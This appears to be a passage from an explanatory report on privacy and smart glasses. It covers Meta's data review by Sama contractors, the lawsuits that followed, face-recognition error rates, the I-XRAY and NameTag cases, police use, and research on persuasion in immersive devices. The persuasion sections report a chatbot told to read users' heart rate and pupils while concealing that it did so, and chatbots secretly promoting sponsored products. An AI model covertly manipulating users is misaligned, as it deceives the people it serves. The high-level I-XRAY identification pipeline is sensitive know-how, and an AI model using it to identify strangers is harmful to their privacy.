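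All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are probably better at reading small signs and recognising places, so the scores may understate what is possible now, although newer models still cannot find evidence that a video does not contain.

### What Meta keeps and who may see it

The protection a recording receives on Meta's glasses depends on how the wearer made it. Meta (2026), in *Meta's AI Glasses: Your Questions Answered*, responds to the question of who can see a wearer's photos and videos with "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." Asking Meta AI about a picture counts as sharing it. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* sets out the differences, based partly on statements from the company:

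| What the wearer does | Where the recording goes | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo or video for the gallery | The glasses, then the phone | The wearer, unless they share it |
| Does the same with "cloud media" on | Meta's servers as well, for 30 days | Meta says it does not use these images for advertising or AI training |
| Asks Meta AI about something in view | Meta's servers, but not the wearer's gallery | Contractors may review and label it to train Meta's AI |
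| Speaks to the assistant | Meta's servers, as a recording and a transcript | Software and human reviewers, to improve the assistant |

A wearer may not think of the third row as sharing. Someone who asks the glasses to read a bank letter hears the answer and finds no photograph in the gallery, so they have little reason to suspect that Meta has kept one. This matters most to blind people, who may rely on the assistant to read such documents. Sunglass Hut, which sells the glasses, has prepared answers for worried customers that steer the conversation towards the privacy of photos and the light that warns bystanders. Neither point covers what happens to a picture after the assistant has used it.

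The settings give users only limited control. Users in the European Union can opt out of having Meta store their voice recordings, but users in the United States can only delete them afterwards. Meta deletes recordings that started by mistake within 90 days of detecting the error. Users can also decline to share "Additional Data" about how they use their glasses, but Meta says this setting does not cover photos and videos.

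Engadget describes the cloud setting as opt-in, but Virtual Reality News, citing the digital rights group EFF, reports that it is on by default. Engadget's article is more recent and draws on direct contact with Meta, but wearers would do better to check the app than to rely on either report.

Meta's Quest headsets, by contrast, process raw images of the room on the device, according to a UK privacy policy that took effect on 12 October (Meta, 2026). The main exceptions are crash reports, which can include small fragments of camera data, and pictures that the wearer submits to Meta AI, which Meta uses to develop its products and its AI. On both kinds of device, images that a person shows to the assistant leave the device, while images that a headset needs for tracking can stay on it.

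These terms cover only Meta's own assistant. Footage that VisionClaw sends from the same glasses falls under Google's terms.

### The reviewers in Nairobi

TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* recounts that on 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. Meta had hired Sama to label what appeared in images and video from its glasses, so that its models could learn to recognise it. The workers also read transcripts to check whether the glasses' assistant had answered correctly, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*.

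The workers described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and said bank cards were sometimes visible. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2026), doubted that the people in the videos knew, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Accidental activation, or glasses taken off and left running in a bedroom, would explain some of this footage.

Meta told Engadget that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters the data to protect privacy and help keep identifying information from reviewers. But the first lawsuit over the affair, citing the newspapers, alleges that some workers could still see identifiable faces. Claims about what individual workers saw rest on their own accounts, though several described similar things.

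Reports also differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune said the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reported that users could not turn the processing off. Both could be partly right if Meta treats using the assistant as agreement to share, which would mean wearers could refuse only by giving up the assistant.

The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, saying Sama did not meet its standards. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to keep the work. The timing raises the suspicion that Meta was punishing Sama because its workers had talked, but does not prove it. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened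 investigations.

### The lawsuits and their bystander claims

Customers sued Meta in a federal court in California in March. Hong (2026) explains in *‘Feeding the beast’* that their case is based on the contrast between Meta's advertising, which described the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and its use of human reviewers. The customers allege that Meta concealed the review and used their recordings to train AI without adequate disclosure. Meta told Fortune that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them.

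On 31 August the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add people who had never owned the glasses but appeared in other people's recordings. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, reports that the new claims concern "millions" of bystanders. That figure comes from the plaintiffs, and nobody outside Meta is well placed to count the people its customers have filmed while using the assistant.

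The complaint contends that even bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be filmed have not agreed to let Meta store the footage, use it, and show it to workers overseas. Customers could read the terms before using the assistant, but bystanders have no agreement with Meta and usually cannot tell whether the wearer is saving a holiday video or sending the scene to an AI model.

More suits followed in September, some from users who allege that the glasses captured intimate or sensitive footage of them and exposed it to reviewers abroad (MediaPost, *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses*, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, reports that a 230-page class action combines wiretapping claims with the argument that the glasses are a defective product. The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims. Internal records could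 settle much of the dispute, particularly how often intimate footage reached reviewers and what the filters removed.

Some of those records may be at Sama. On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets.

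## Recognising strangers through smart glasses

The bystanders in the California lawsuit object to Meta storing and using pictures of them, but most people who see such footage would not know who they are. Face recognition could identify them by name within seconds. It also needs far less data than recognising people by their movements. One clear photograph can be enough, and most people have photographs online.

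### From a face to a name

A detection model first locates each face in the picture. Software then crops each face, rotates it until the eyes are level and scales it to a standard size, so that a tilted head does not look like a different person.

Another neural network turns the cropped picture into a faceprint, a list of numbers (often 512). No single number represents nose length or the distance between the eyes. Developers train the network on labelled photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. Researchers have also used this method, similarity learning, on headset movement.

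The system then compares the new faceprint with each stored one. A common measure is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction if each is pictured as an arrow. The score is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the best score is above a threshold, the system reports a match.

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose it is 0.5. Two good photographs of the same woman score 0.72, so they match, while she and a stranger score 0.15. A picture of her in a dim bar scores only 0.45, so the system misses her. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct that mistake, but the system would also wrongly match more strangers who look like someone in the database.

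A match produces a name only if somebody attached one to the stored faceprint. Even without a name, a match shows that the camera has recorded this person before.

### How many matches are wrong

The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. When a system searches for someone who is not in its database, the average number of wrong matches is simple to calculate:

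expected false matches = false-match rate × number of stored faces

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a million faces produces one false match on average, while searches of a wearer's thousand contacts produce an average of one false match per thousand searches.

Even at that low error rate, glasses that checked everyone in view would produce wrong matches because they would run so many searches. Someone who passed 1,000 strangers a day would get about one wrong name daily, even with only 1,000 contacts stored. With a million stored faces, about 630 of the 1,000 strangers would match at least one wrong person.

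The false match rate is also an average over pairs of people, and relatives look more alike than most pairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. At 100 times the rate, the wearer with 1,000 contacts would get a wrong name for one stranger in ten.

### Where the stored faces come from

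The same glasses and the same three models could help someone remember a colleague's name or tell them who is sitting opposite on a train. The difference lies in the database. These sizes are illustrative, and the false-match rate is one in a million throughout:

| Source of the faces | Number stored | False matches expected per stranger | Whom the wearer could recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the wearer has saved | 1,000 | 0.001 | Acquaintances |
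| A police watchlist | 10,000 | 0.01 | People the police are looking for |
| A social network's users in one city | 1 million | 1 | Local users, including complete strangers |
| Photographs from the public web | 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost anyone with a picture online |

A larger database exposes more people to identification and produces more false matches. An operator can reduce false matches by raising the similarity score required for a match, but the system will then miss more of the people it is looking for. The usual alternative is to show a list of likely candidates and have someone choose among them.

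People in the first row have at least met the wearer, but those in the last row may never have joined any service or heard of the company that holds their faceprint, because a friend or employer could have posted the photograph.

### I-XRAY

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a wearer could recognise strangers without owning a database. Their project, I-XRAY, combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with existing services.

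The glasses streamed live video to Instagram, and a computer program scanned the stream for faces. When it found one, it submitted the picture to PimEyes, a public search engine that finds other photographs of the same person on the web. The program collected the text of the pages where those photographs appeared, and a large language model extracted the person's likely name and details such as their job. The program then looked up the name on a people-search site, which could supply a home address, a phone number and relatives' names. The results appeared in an app on the wearer's phone.

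The students said they had identified dozens of people this way without those people's knowledge. In a demonstration video, they approached strangers and used the results to pretend they had met before. They published instructions for people to remove themselves from the search services, but did not release the code.

A face search returns a list of pages, some of them about other people. The language model read and compared these pages, which used to take an investigator an evening. Comparing them can also weed out false matches, because a name that appears on four of six pages is probably right. Comparison helps less when the person has only one photograph online or shares a name with hundreds of others.

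I-XRAY was a demonstration, and its developers published no error rate. It showed that a glasses maker cannot prevent face recognition merely by leaving it out of its own software, because the recognition happened on other companies' servers. A phone camera would have worked just as well, though the stranger might have noticed a phone pointed at them.

### NameTag

In February 2026 The New York Times reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to add face recognition to its glasses under the name NameTag. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered two versions, one that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another that would recognise a wider range of people.

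EFF quotes one of the documents, which proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment" when likely critics would be busy with other concerns. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and 63 other organisations responded with a letter of protest to Meta, to the maker of Ray-Bans and to several government bodies (EPIC, 2026).

On 4 June WIRED reported that Meta had already put much of the system into Meta AI, the phone app that works with the glasses. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) explains that the app contained three models, one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to compute faceprints. The app would have compared each faceprint with others stored on the phone and shown a "Person recognised" alert if it found a match. Otherwise, it would have cropped and indexed the face and kept it on the phone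 for later processing.

Meta had not switched the system on and users could not, but other people confirmed that the parts were there. EFF says its technologists verified WIRED's findings through static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Glasses Companion App Hides A Complete Face Recognition System* reports that independent researchers ran the whole process. They loaded a faceprint of the philosopher Michel Foucault into the database and gave the system a portrait of him, which it reported as a match. This test showed that the parts worked together, but it did not measure how often they would make mistakes on a busy street.

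Accounts of when the code arrived differ slightly. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* describes the system as embedded since January. WIRED itself claims only that much of the machinery was in the app as early as January. According to Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, Meta added the code in pieces over several months, which fits the other evidence. Android Authority notes that by May a version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

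People had downloaded the app to more than 50 million phones, many times the number of glasses Meta sells in a year, so most of those phones probably had no glasses connected. The figure measures how widely Meta distributed the dormant code. Nobody has shown that the app scanned any bystander for an ordinary user.

Meta released a new version on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report. It no longer contained the recognition software, the alert or the folder for unknown faces, though WIRED found a few leftovers, including a dead link to a recognised person's profile.

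### Meta's explanation

Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said that nothing had shipped to consumers, that Meta had made no final decision, and that it was "not building a central face database". Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Meta could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". The software was on customers' phones, so Stone's statement is true only if "feature" means something customers can use.

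Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use, how long the app would keep unknown faces, or whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers. It also did not explain why it had removed the code, though the timing strongly suggests that the report prompted the removal.

Keeping the database on the phone was less reassuring than it sounds. *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, in The A.V. Club, quotes WIRED as saying that the app was configured to let the database receive updates from Meta. Meta could therefore have decided whose faces were in the database even if the comparison happened entirely on the phone. The same code would have worked with a list of only friends or a list of local strangers.

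WIRED's later report, *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, revealed that Meta had also licensed software from Rank One Computing, a company that gets about 80% of its revenue from government clients. The licence was tied to a test version of the app and allowed up to 10 million stored faceprints. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a database that size would produce, on average, ten false matches for every stranger. The limit is far higher than anyone would need to recognise their friends, but it may simply be a standard term in Rank One's licences, so it is weak evidence that Meta planned to recognise 10 million people.

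Meta is still considering the idea. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had called WIRED's reporting "incredibly misleading". In July he confirmed that the company was exploring face recognition for blind people and people with memory problems (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He again said the aim was to recognise people the wearer knows.

### The faceprint lawsuit

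Two fathers and their children, from Illinois and California, sued Meta in a federal court in Chicago on 4 September. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that the company used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, and that the system could compare faces captured by the glasses with faceprints Meta had extracted from those photographs. They also claim that image generators such as Emu retain biometric information about the people in their training pictures.

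These allegations go well beyond what WIRED and EFF documented in the app, which was software that could compute and compare faceprints. Neither found a collection of faceprints made from Facebook photographs, and Meta has declined to say whether one exists. Meta told WIRED that the suit is "without merit" and misrepresents its work. If the case proceeds, the court could order Meta to produce records that would show whether such a collection exists.

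The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose image has appeared on Facebook or Instagram since September 2021. This would include people without accounts, whose pictures the complaint also covers, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The court had not approved any of the proposed groups when Sumsub wrote in September 2026.

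The suit relies partly on Illinois's biometric privacy law and seeks $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a million Illinois residents each had one negligent violation, they would be owed $1 billion in total. Meta has previously settled biometric data cases for $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas. It shut down Facebook's original face-recognition system in 2021.

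### Police and immigration officers

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that railway police in Zhengzhou, China, had worn face-recognition glasses during the Lunar New Year rush, and that, according to state media, they had used them to catch seven wanted people and 26 people travelling under false identities. The glasses were wired to a handheld device, and their maker said the system could search through 10,000 suspects in a tenth of a second.

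The totals from Zhengzhou leave out any mistaken stops. At a false-match rate of one in a million, each innocent passenger would have a 1% chance of matching one of 10,000 suspects. If officers scanned 20,000 passengers, they would get about 200 false alarms, compared with the 33 people they reportedly caught over the whole period. Officers could reject most of these by checking identity papers, but each check would delay an innocent passenger.

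In the United States, the documented use is mostly filming. A Customs and Border Protection agent wore Meta's glasses to an immigration raid in Los Angeles on 30 June 2025, according to 404 Media's *A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid*. 404 Media could not confirm that the agent recorded anything, and Meta had no contract with the agency. 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* describes a later case in which pictures showed that the recording light on an agent's glasses was on.

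In *Immigration agents wearing Meta’s AI glasses is a huge red flag*, The Independent used video, news photographs and media reports to count six states where immigration agents had worn the glasses during operations. In Evanston, Illinois, a protester filmed two Border Patrol agents wearing them in a car park on 17 December. In *Minneapolis*, heise online relays a report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers also filmed with them in that city.

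None of this shows that the glasses recognised anybody. ICE's face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, runs on a phone that the officer holds up to a person's face. According to Fortune (2026), an ICE agent in Maine told members of the public that their faces had been scanned, adding "We have a nice little database", but the remark doesn't establish that glasses did the scanning.

An official at the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, confirmed to 404 Media that ICE was exploring glasses that would work with Mobile Fortify. With such glasses, an officer could check a whole crowd without raising a phone or asking anyone to stand still.

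404 Media reported in 2025 that the app draws on a database of about 200 million images. If one comparison in a million gave a false match, a search for someone not in the database would produce about 200 wrong matches, so the agency presumably uses a stricter threshold or shows officers only the best candidates. In January 2026, 404 Media described an official's testimony that the app had given two different wrong names for the same detained woman.

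*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Homeland Security document with plans to issue the app to local police. If glasses that work with the app arrive, local officers as well as federal agents may therefore use them.

The rules on private glasses have been unclear. 404 Media describes a departmental ban on recording with personal devices. Fortune describes a narrower rule against using them, without reasonable suspicion, to record people engaged in protest or other protected speech. In August, an ICE memo warned agents that they could not wear Meta glasses while working (Bell, 2026, *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*). A ban on Meta's glasses would not necessarily prevent ICE from issuing different glasses itself.

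### What the recording light tells people

Meta's glasses have a small light on the front of the frame that comes on when the wearer takes a photograph or records video. It shows bystanders that the camera is in use, but it looks the same whether the wearer is filming a birthday, asking an assistant about a plant or streaming to a program like I-XRAY. It also cannot show how the pictures will be used later, and a wearer can run a holiday photograph through a face search a month after taking it.

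Bystanders also can't rely on the recording light being visible. Meta designed the glasses not to record when something covers the light, but Android Authority mentions hobbyists who physically disable it so that they can film in secret. EPIC told regulators that the light is small and easily hidden, and warned that face recognition would expose people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics.

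The best measurements of how often people notice such lights come from laptops. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues switched on a computer's webcam light while volunteers did tasks in front of it. Only 45% noticed while working on the computer, and 5% while working on paper at the same desk. A stranger's glasses may attract more attention than a familiar laptop, but they are further away, often moving, and sometimes in bright sunlight. These figures cannot be applied directly to glasses, but they give little reason to expect most passers-by to notice the light.

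A recording light can still be useful to someone who is already watching. In the Border Patrol case, the light was the evidence that the agent was recording. In the Los Angeles case, the evidence did not show a light, so it remained unclear whether the glasses were recording. The light helps to hold wearers to account afterwards, but gives people little chance to object beforehand.

### What bystanders want

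*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 people who had been near a researcher wearing mock-up glasses in cafés. Most were indifferent or negative. Their answers depended on circumstances, including what they were doing at the time, and many were interested in being asked for permission or in having a way to block recording.

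The study is small and dates from 2014, and most of the people in the café were reacting to something they had never seen. Since then, familiarity could have made people more relaxed about cameras, or reports of secret filming could have made them more wary. The café customers' attitudes to recording also don't show what they would think of a device that could name them.

A wearer can ask permission from a companion at a table, but not from everyone on a station platform. Face recognition software also cannot tell whether someone has agreed to be recognised until it has computed their faceprint and compared it with the list of people who have. A system that names only consenting friends must therefore still process everybody who walks past. How it treats the others matters a great deal, because it could delete each unmatched faceprint within a fraction of a second or store the unknown faces,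 as NameTag's code would have done.

### Recognition as an aid

Every day, blind people have to work out who has just entered a room, often by waiting for someone to speak. Bosworth said that help with this was the most common request Meta received from blind users, who wanted to know which of the people they knew were present, not to search a worldwide database. He described a similar request from veterans with brain injuries, who wanted to be told who they were talking to and what history they shared.

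Bosworth has an interest in making this case, and a month earlier Meta would not tell WIRED whether NameTag was for blind people. But the need is real, and it extends to people with prosopagnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognise faces, sometimes even those of close relatives. Estimates commonly put its prevalence at around 2%. Some older aids already meet part of this need. The OrCam MyEye, for example, is a camera that clips to ordinary glasses and can announce people whose faces its owner has saved.

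*A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program built by researchers from Cornell and Facebook. It used a phone's camera and tagged photographs to recognise the user's Facebook friends. Six people with visual impairments tried it in their daily lives and kept diaries. Most found it helpful, but they complained of poor accuracy and had trouble pointing the camera at a face they could not see. Glasses would make aiming easier because the camera faces the same way as the wearer.

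Such an aid needs only a small database, which also makes it more accurate. If a blind wearer stores 200 people, a device with a false-match rate of one in a million would misname about one stranger in 5,000. Even if the designers lowered the threshold to recognise more friends in bad light, and the false-match rate rose tenfold, it would misname about one in 500. A wrong name can be embarrassing or even dangerous for someone who cannot check it by looking, so the device should probably present a name as less certain when the match score is close to the threshold.

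However, the word "contacts" can cover very different designs. A person's Facebook friends may include hundreds of people they have never met, and NameTag's invitation to remember "the people you met" would cover anyone who once stood in front of the camera. None of those people would necessarily have agreed. In a stricter design, each friend would approve a request on their own phone before the wearer's glasses could store their faceprint, and could withdraw that approval later. The glasses or the wearer's phone would compare faces, delete unmatched ones at once, and keep no log of where anyone was recognised.

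Such a system would give a blind person most of what Bosworth described without naming strangers. It would be less useful to someone with memory loss, who may most need help recognising a neighbour or carer who has never approved a request. A wearer could ask such people in person, and many would agree. But a former partner who had consented during the relationship would need to remember to withdraw consent, or the glasses would keep recognising them.

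## Using the inferences to persuade and to supervise

Recognising a person or guessing their mood has little effect on them until somebody acts on the result. A company might use it to decide what to sell them and how, and an employer or teacher might use it to grade them. Both practices are older than headsets, but critics worry about immersive devices because they can track how a person reacts and change what they see and hear next.

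### The feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg, who co-wrote *Truth in Motion*, is a computer scientist who worked on augmented reality for the US Air Force in the early 1990s. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he compares such a device to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature, compares it with a target, and switches the heating on or off. The wearer takes the place of the house, and the target is whatever a sponsor has paid for. An AI system shows or says something, detects the wearer's reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats this until it reaches the target.

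Rosenberg gives the example of someone wearing augmented reality glasses in a coffeehouse. While the wearer is looking elsewhere, the system adds a lifelike couple at the next table, who start chatting about their new car. The system has identified the wearer as someone who wants to buy one. If the wearer's gaze and pupils suggest interest when the couple mention the engine, they talk more about performance, and if the wearer's attention fades when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject. The wearer never speaks to the couple and may never find out that they were an advert.

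This is a forecast. Most of the glasses people now buy have no display, so they could not do this. The thermostat comparison also overstates a sponsor's control, because software often misreads emotions and people can ignore a sales pitch, whereas a thermometer is accurate and a heater reliably warms a room.

### A worked example

In mathematical terms, the system chooses the action with the highest expected reward:

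best action = the *a* that maximises Σ P(*s* | *d*) × R(*a*, *s*)

Here *d* is the sensor data and *s* is a state the user might be in, such as "worried about the price". P(*s* | *d*) is the probability of that state given the data, and R(*a*, *s*) is the average reward from taking action *a* with a user in that state. The sum covers all possible states. Whoever runs the system decides what counts as a reward.

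Suppose that a shop has two sales messages and that its reward is a sale. Half its customers care mainly about price and half about quality. These are the shares who buy after hearing each message:

| Message | Customers who care about price | Customers who care about quality |
|---|---|---|
| "It's on sale" | 12% | 4% |
| "It will last for decades" | 3% | 10% |

If the shop knows nothing about individual customers, it should always mention the sale, because that message persuades an average of 80 in every 1,000 customers to buy, while the other persuades 65. If it knew every customer's type, it could give each one the message more likely to persuade them, and 110 in every 1,000 would buy.

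Suppose the shop infers each customer's type from sensor data and is right 63% of the time, the accuracy that models reached when inferring *Beat Saber* players' sex and mental health. For a customer who seems to care about quality, the durability message has an expected success rate of 7.4% (0.63 × 10% + 0.37 × 3%), against 7.0% for the sale message. Matching messages to these guesses would produce about 82 sales per 1,000 customers, only two more than sending everyone the same message. With 80% accuracy it would produce 95. An inference's value to a seller therefore depends heavily on its accuracy, and also on how differently the two groups respond.

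The system also has to learn from results, and it learns very slowly from purchases. If a customer hears about the sale and buys nothing, the probability that they care about price falls only from 50% to 48%, since most price-conscious customers would not have bought anything either. A smile or a glance can provide feedback every few seconds, which is why sensors matter so much to Rosenberg's argument. However, a system that learns from smiles may choose messages that amuse people without selling anything.

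### Adverts built into the surroundings

*Identifying Manipulative Advertising Techniques in XR Through Scenario Construction* (Mhaidli and Schaub, 2021) presents seven scenarios of how advertisers might use immersive devices, based on existing advertising practices and how the technology is developing. It distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement or works against their interests.

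In one scenario, a furniture app shows customers a sofa in their own living room but makes it look brighter and better than it is. In another, glasses detect hunger from the wearer's sweat, and the navigation app leads the wearer past a fast-food restaurant. In a third, a sports brand puts its logo over rival logos on passers-by's T-shirts to seem popular. In a fourth, a politician's campaign hides closed shops and homeless people from view to make the economy seem healthy.

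Mhaidli and Schaub identify five techniques from these scenarios: misleading previews of products, artificially induced emotions, adverts timed for moments of weakness, emotional manipulation through extreme personalisation, and distortion of reality. They acknowledged in 2021 that nobody knew whether the scenarios would come true or how they would affect people.

Some of these techniques need a display that can change the wearer's surroundings. A virtual logo on a stranger's shirt might look like part of the street, unlike a web advert, which usually sits in a box that a reader can learn to ignore. Two people walking together could also see different logos, which would make the practice hard for either to notice. Rosenberg adds that a system could guide shoppers towards expensive products by making one aisle look slightly brighter. In *Truth in Motion*, Nair and colleagues suggest that picking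 up a can of soup could trigger a promotion based on the wearer's shopping habits.

Documented advertising is much cruder. In *Shockvertising, Malware, and a Lack of Accountability*, Mhaidli, Rajaram and colleagues (2023) went through 8,227 listings in virtual reality app stores and found 87 experiences that existed mainly to promote something, such as a film or a holiday destination. People had to choose to open them, and half lasted less than about 13 minutes. In 51, users could exit only through the headset's own menu or by taking the headset off. Two Expedia experiences opened a page in the user's web browser when the user stood in a particular spot, without any indication in the headset.

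Only 38 of the 87 linked to a privacy policy or terms of use. Twenty-three of these documents mentioned using people's data to personalise or target marketing, but none explained how. The researchers did not report any advert that adjusted to a user's emotions.

### Characters that watch and imitate

Rosenberg expects shops and restaurants to use virtual salespeople, which could read a customer's face and voice while talking and change their own appearance and manner to suit each customer. Rosenberg is particularly concerned about characters that copy a person's gestures or blend some of the person's features into their own faces, because people tend to trust those who resemble them.

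Researchers tested imitation in headsets long before AI characters could hold a conversation. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had students listen to a virtual character argue for a campus security policy. The character copied some students' head movements after a four-second delay, and for the others it replayed another person's recorded movements. Students found the imitating character more persuasive, and few noticed the imitation. This technique requires no inference about the user's emotions. But a later study by Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton, *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (2016), found no reliable effect on trust. Imitation may therefore work only in some conditions.

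Characters in mixed reality can also refer to real objects by turning towards or approaching them, whereas a chatbot on a laptop can only mention them. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) describes a virtual dog that appeared on the floor of a real room and tried to influence people's behaviour, partly by turning towards a real rubbish bin.

### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

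The best-known evidence that it does comes from online debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people spend ten minutes debating an assigned proposition with either another person or GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

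When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

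These figures compare GPT-4 with people, so they don't isolate the effect of personal information. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the six facts against GPT-4 without them. The researchers originally reported a significant difference between the two, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase.

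A much larger study found that the benefit of personalisation was close to zero. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They tested three ways of personalising the arguments, using participants' opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some cases nine further details such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and never more than one point.

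Other changes mattered more. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The two studies are compatible, because the debate experiment was too small to rule out a minor effect. The larger study is better evidence that a list of personal details adds little to a model's persuasiveness.

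That finding does not show whether Rosenberg's loop would work, because the details in both studies stayed the same throughout the conversation. Any conversation still gives a model some feedback, because it can respond to what the person says. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, though the conversations also contained more information.

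Incorrect inferences about a person can make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A system that misreads its users could therefore lose sales.

### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

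Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested something much closer to the loop. Twenty-four people wore a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while they talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held on an everyday subject such as AI in education.

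In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone, and avoid mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned only halfway through the session that the chatbot could use their signals.

Before they were told, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, their opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The average shift was 0.57 points greater with sensing, on a seven-point scale.

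These are large differences, but the experiment cannot show that the signals caused them, because the chatbot's instructions changed at the same time. With sensing, the chatbot made more statements and used question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without sensing. This more assertive style could have been what persuaded people. In an earlier trial, judges saw clear signs of adaptation to emotion only when the chatbot had both the signals and the instruction to use them. The signals therefore changed what it wrote, but it may still have misread them. A better test would keep the instructions the same and give the chatbot either the participant's own signals or somebody else's.

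After participants learned about the sensing, the advantage it gave in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance. The effect on their opinions did not clearly change. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the drop in ratings. Knowing about the sensing also did not help people see how it worked. One participant said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

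The headset may also make an advert more persuasive. According to *Immersive XR That Moves People* (2026), people who saw an advert in a headset were more inclined to buy the product than those who saw it on a flat screen, apparently because they felt more empathy and not because they understood it better. However, people who intend to buy a product don't always do so, and the effect may fade. Mhaidli and Schaub cite an earlier study in which virtual reality adverts did better than video at first, but people's interest in buying then fell significantly.

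### Why companies might not bother

AI can be very persuasive on an ordinary screen, without sensors. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly made a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those books, 61.2% chose one. Clear labels and a warning reduced that share only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

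A company that can get this result by adding instructions to a chatbot has less reason to invest in reading users' pupils, which could also anger customers if they found out. Mhaidli, Fidan and Schaub interviewed 22 virtual reality users for *Intriguing, Concerning, and Questioning the Impact on Immersion* (2025), and many worried that adverts would spoil the experience. At the time, advertising was not a major source of income for virtual reality apps.

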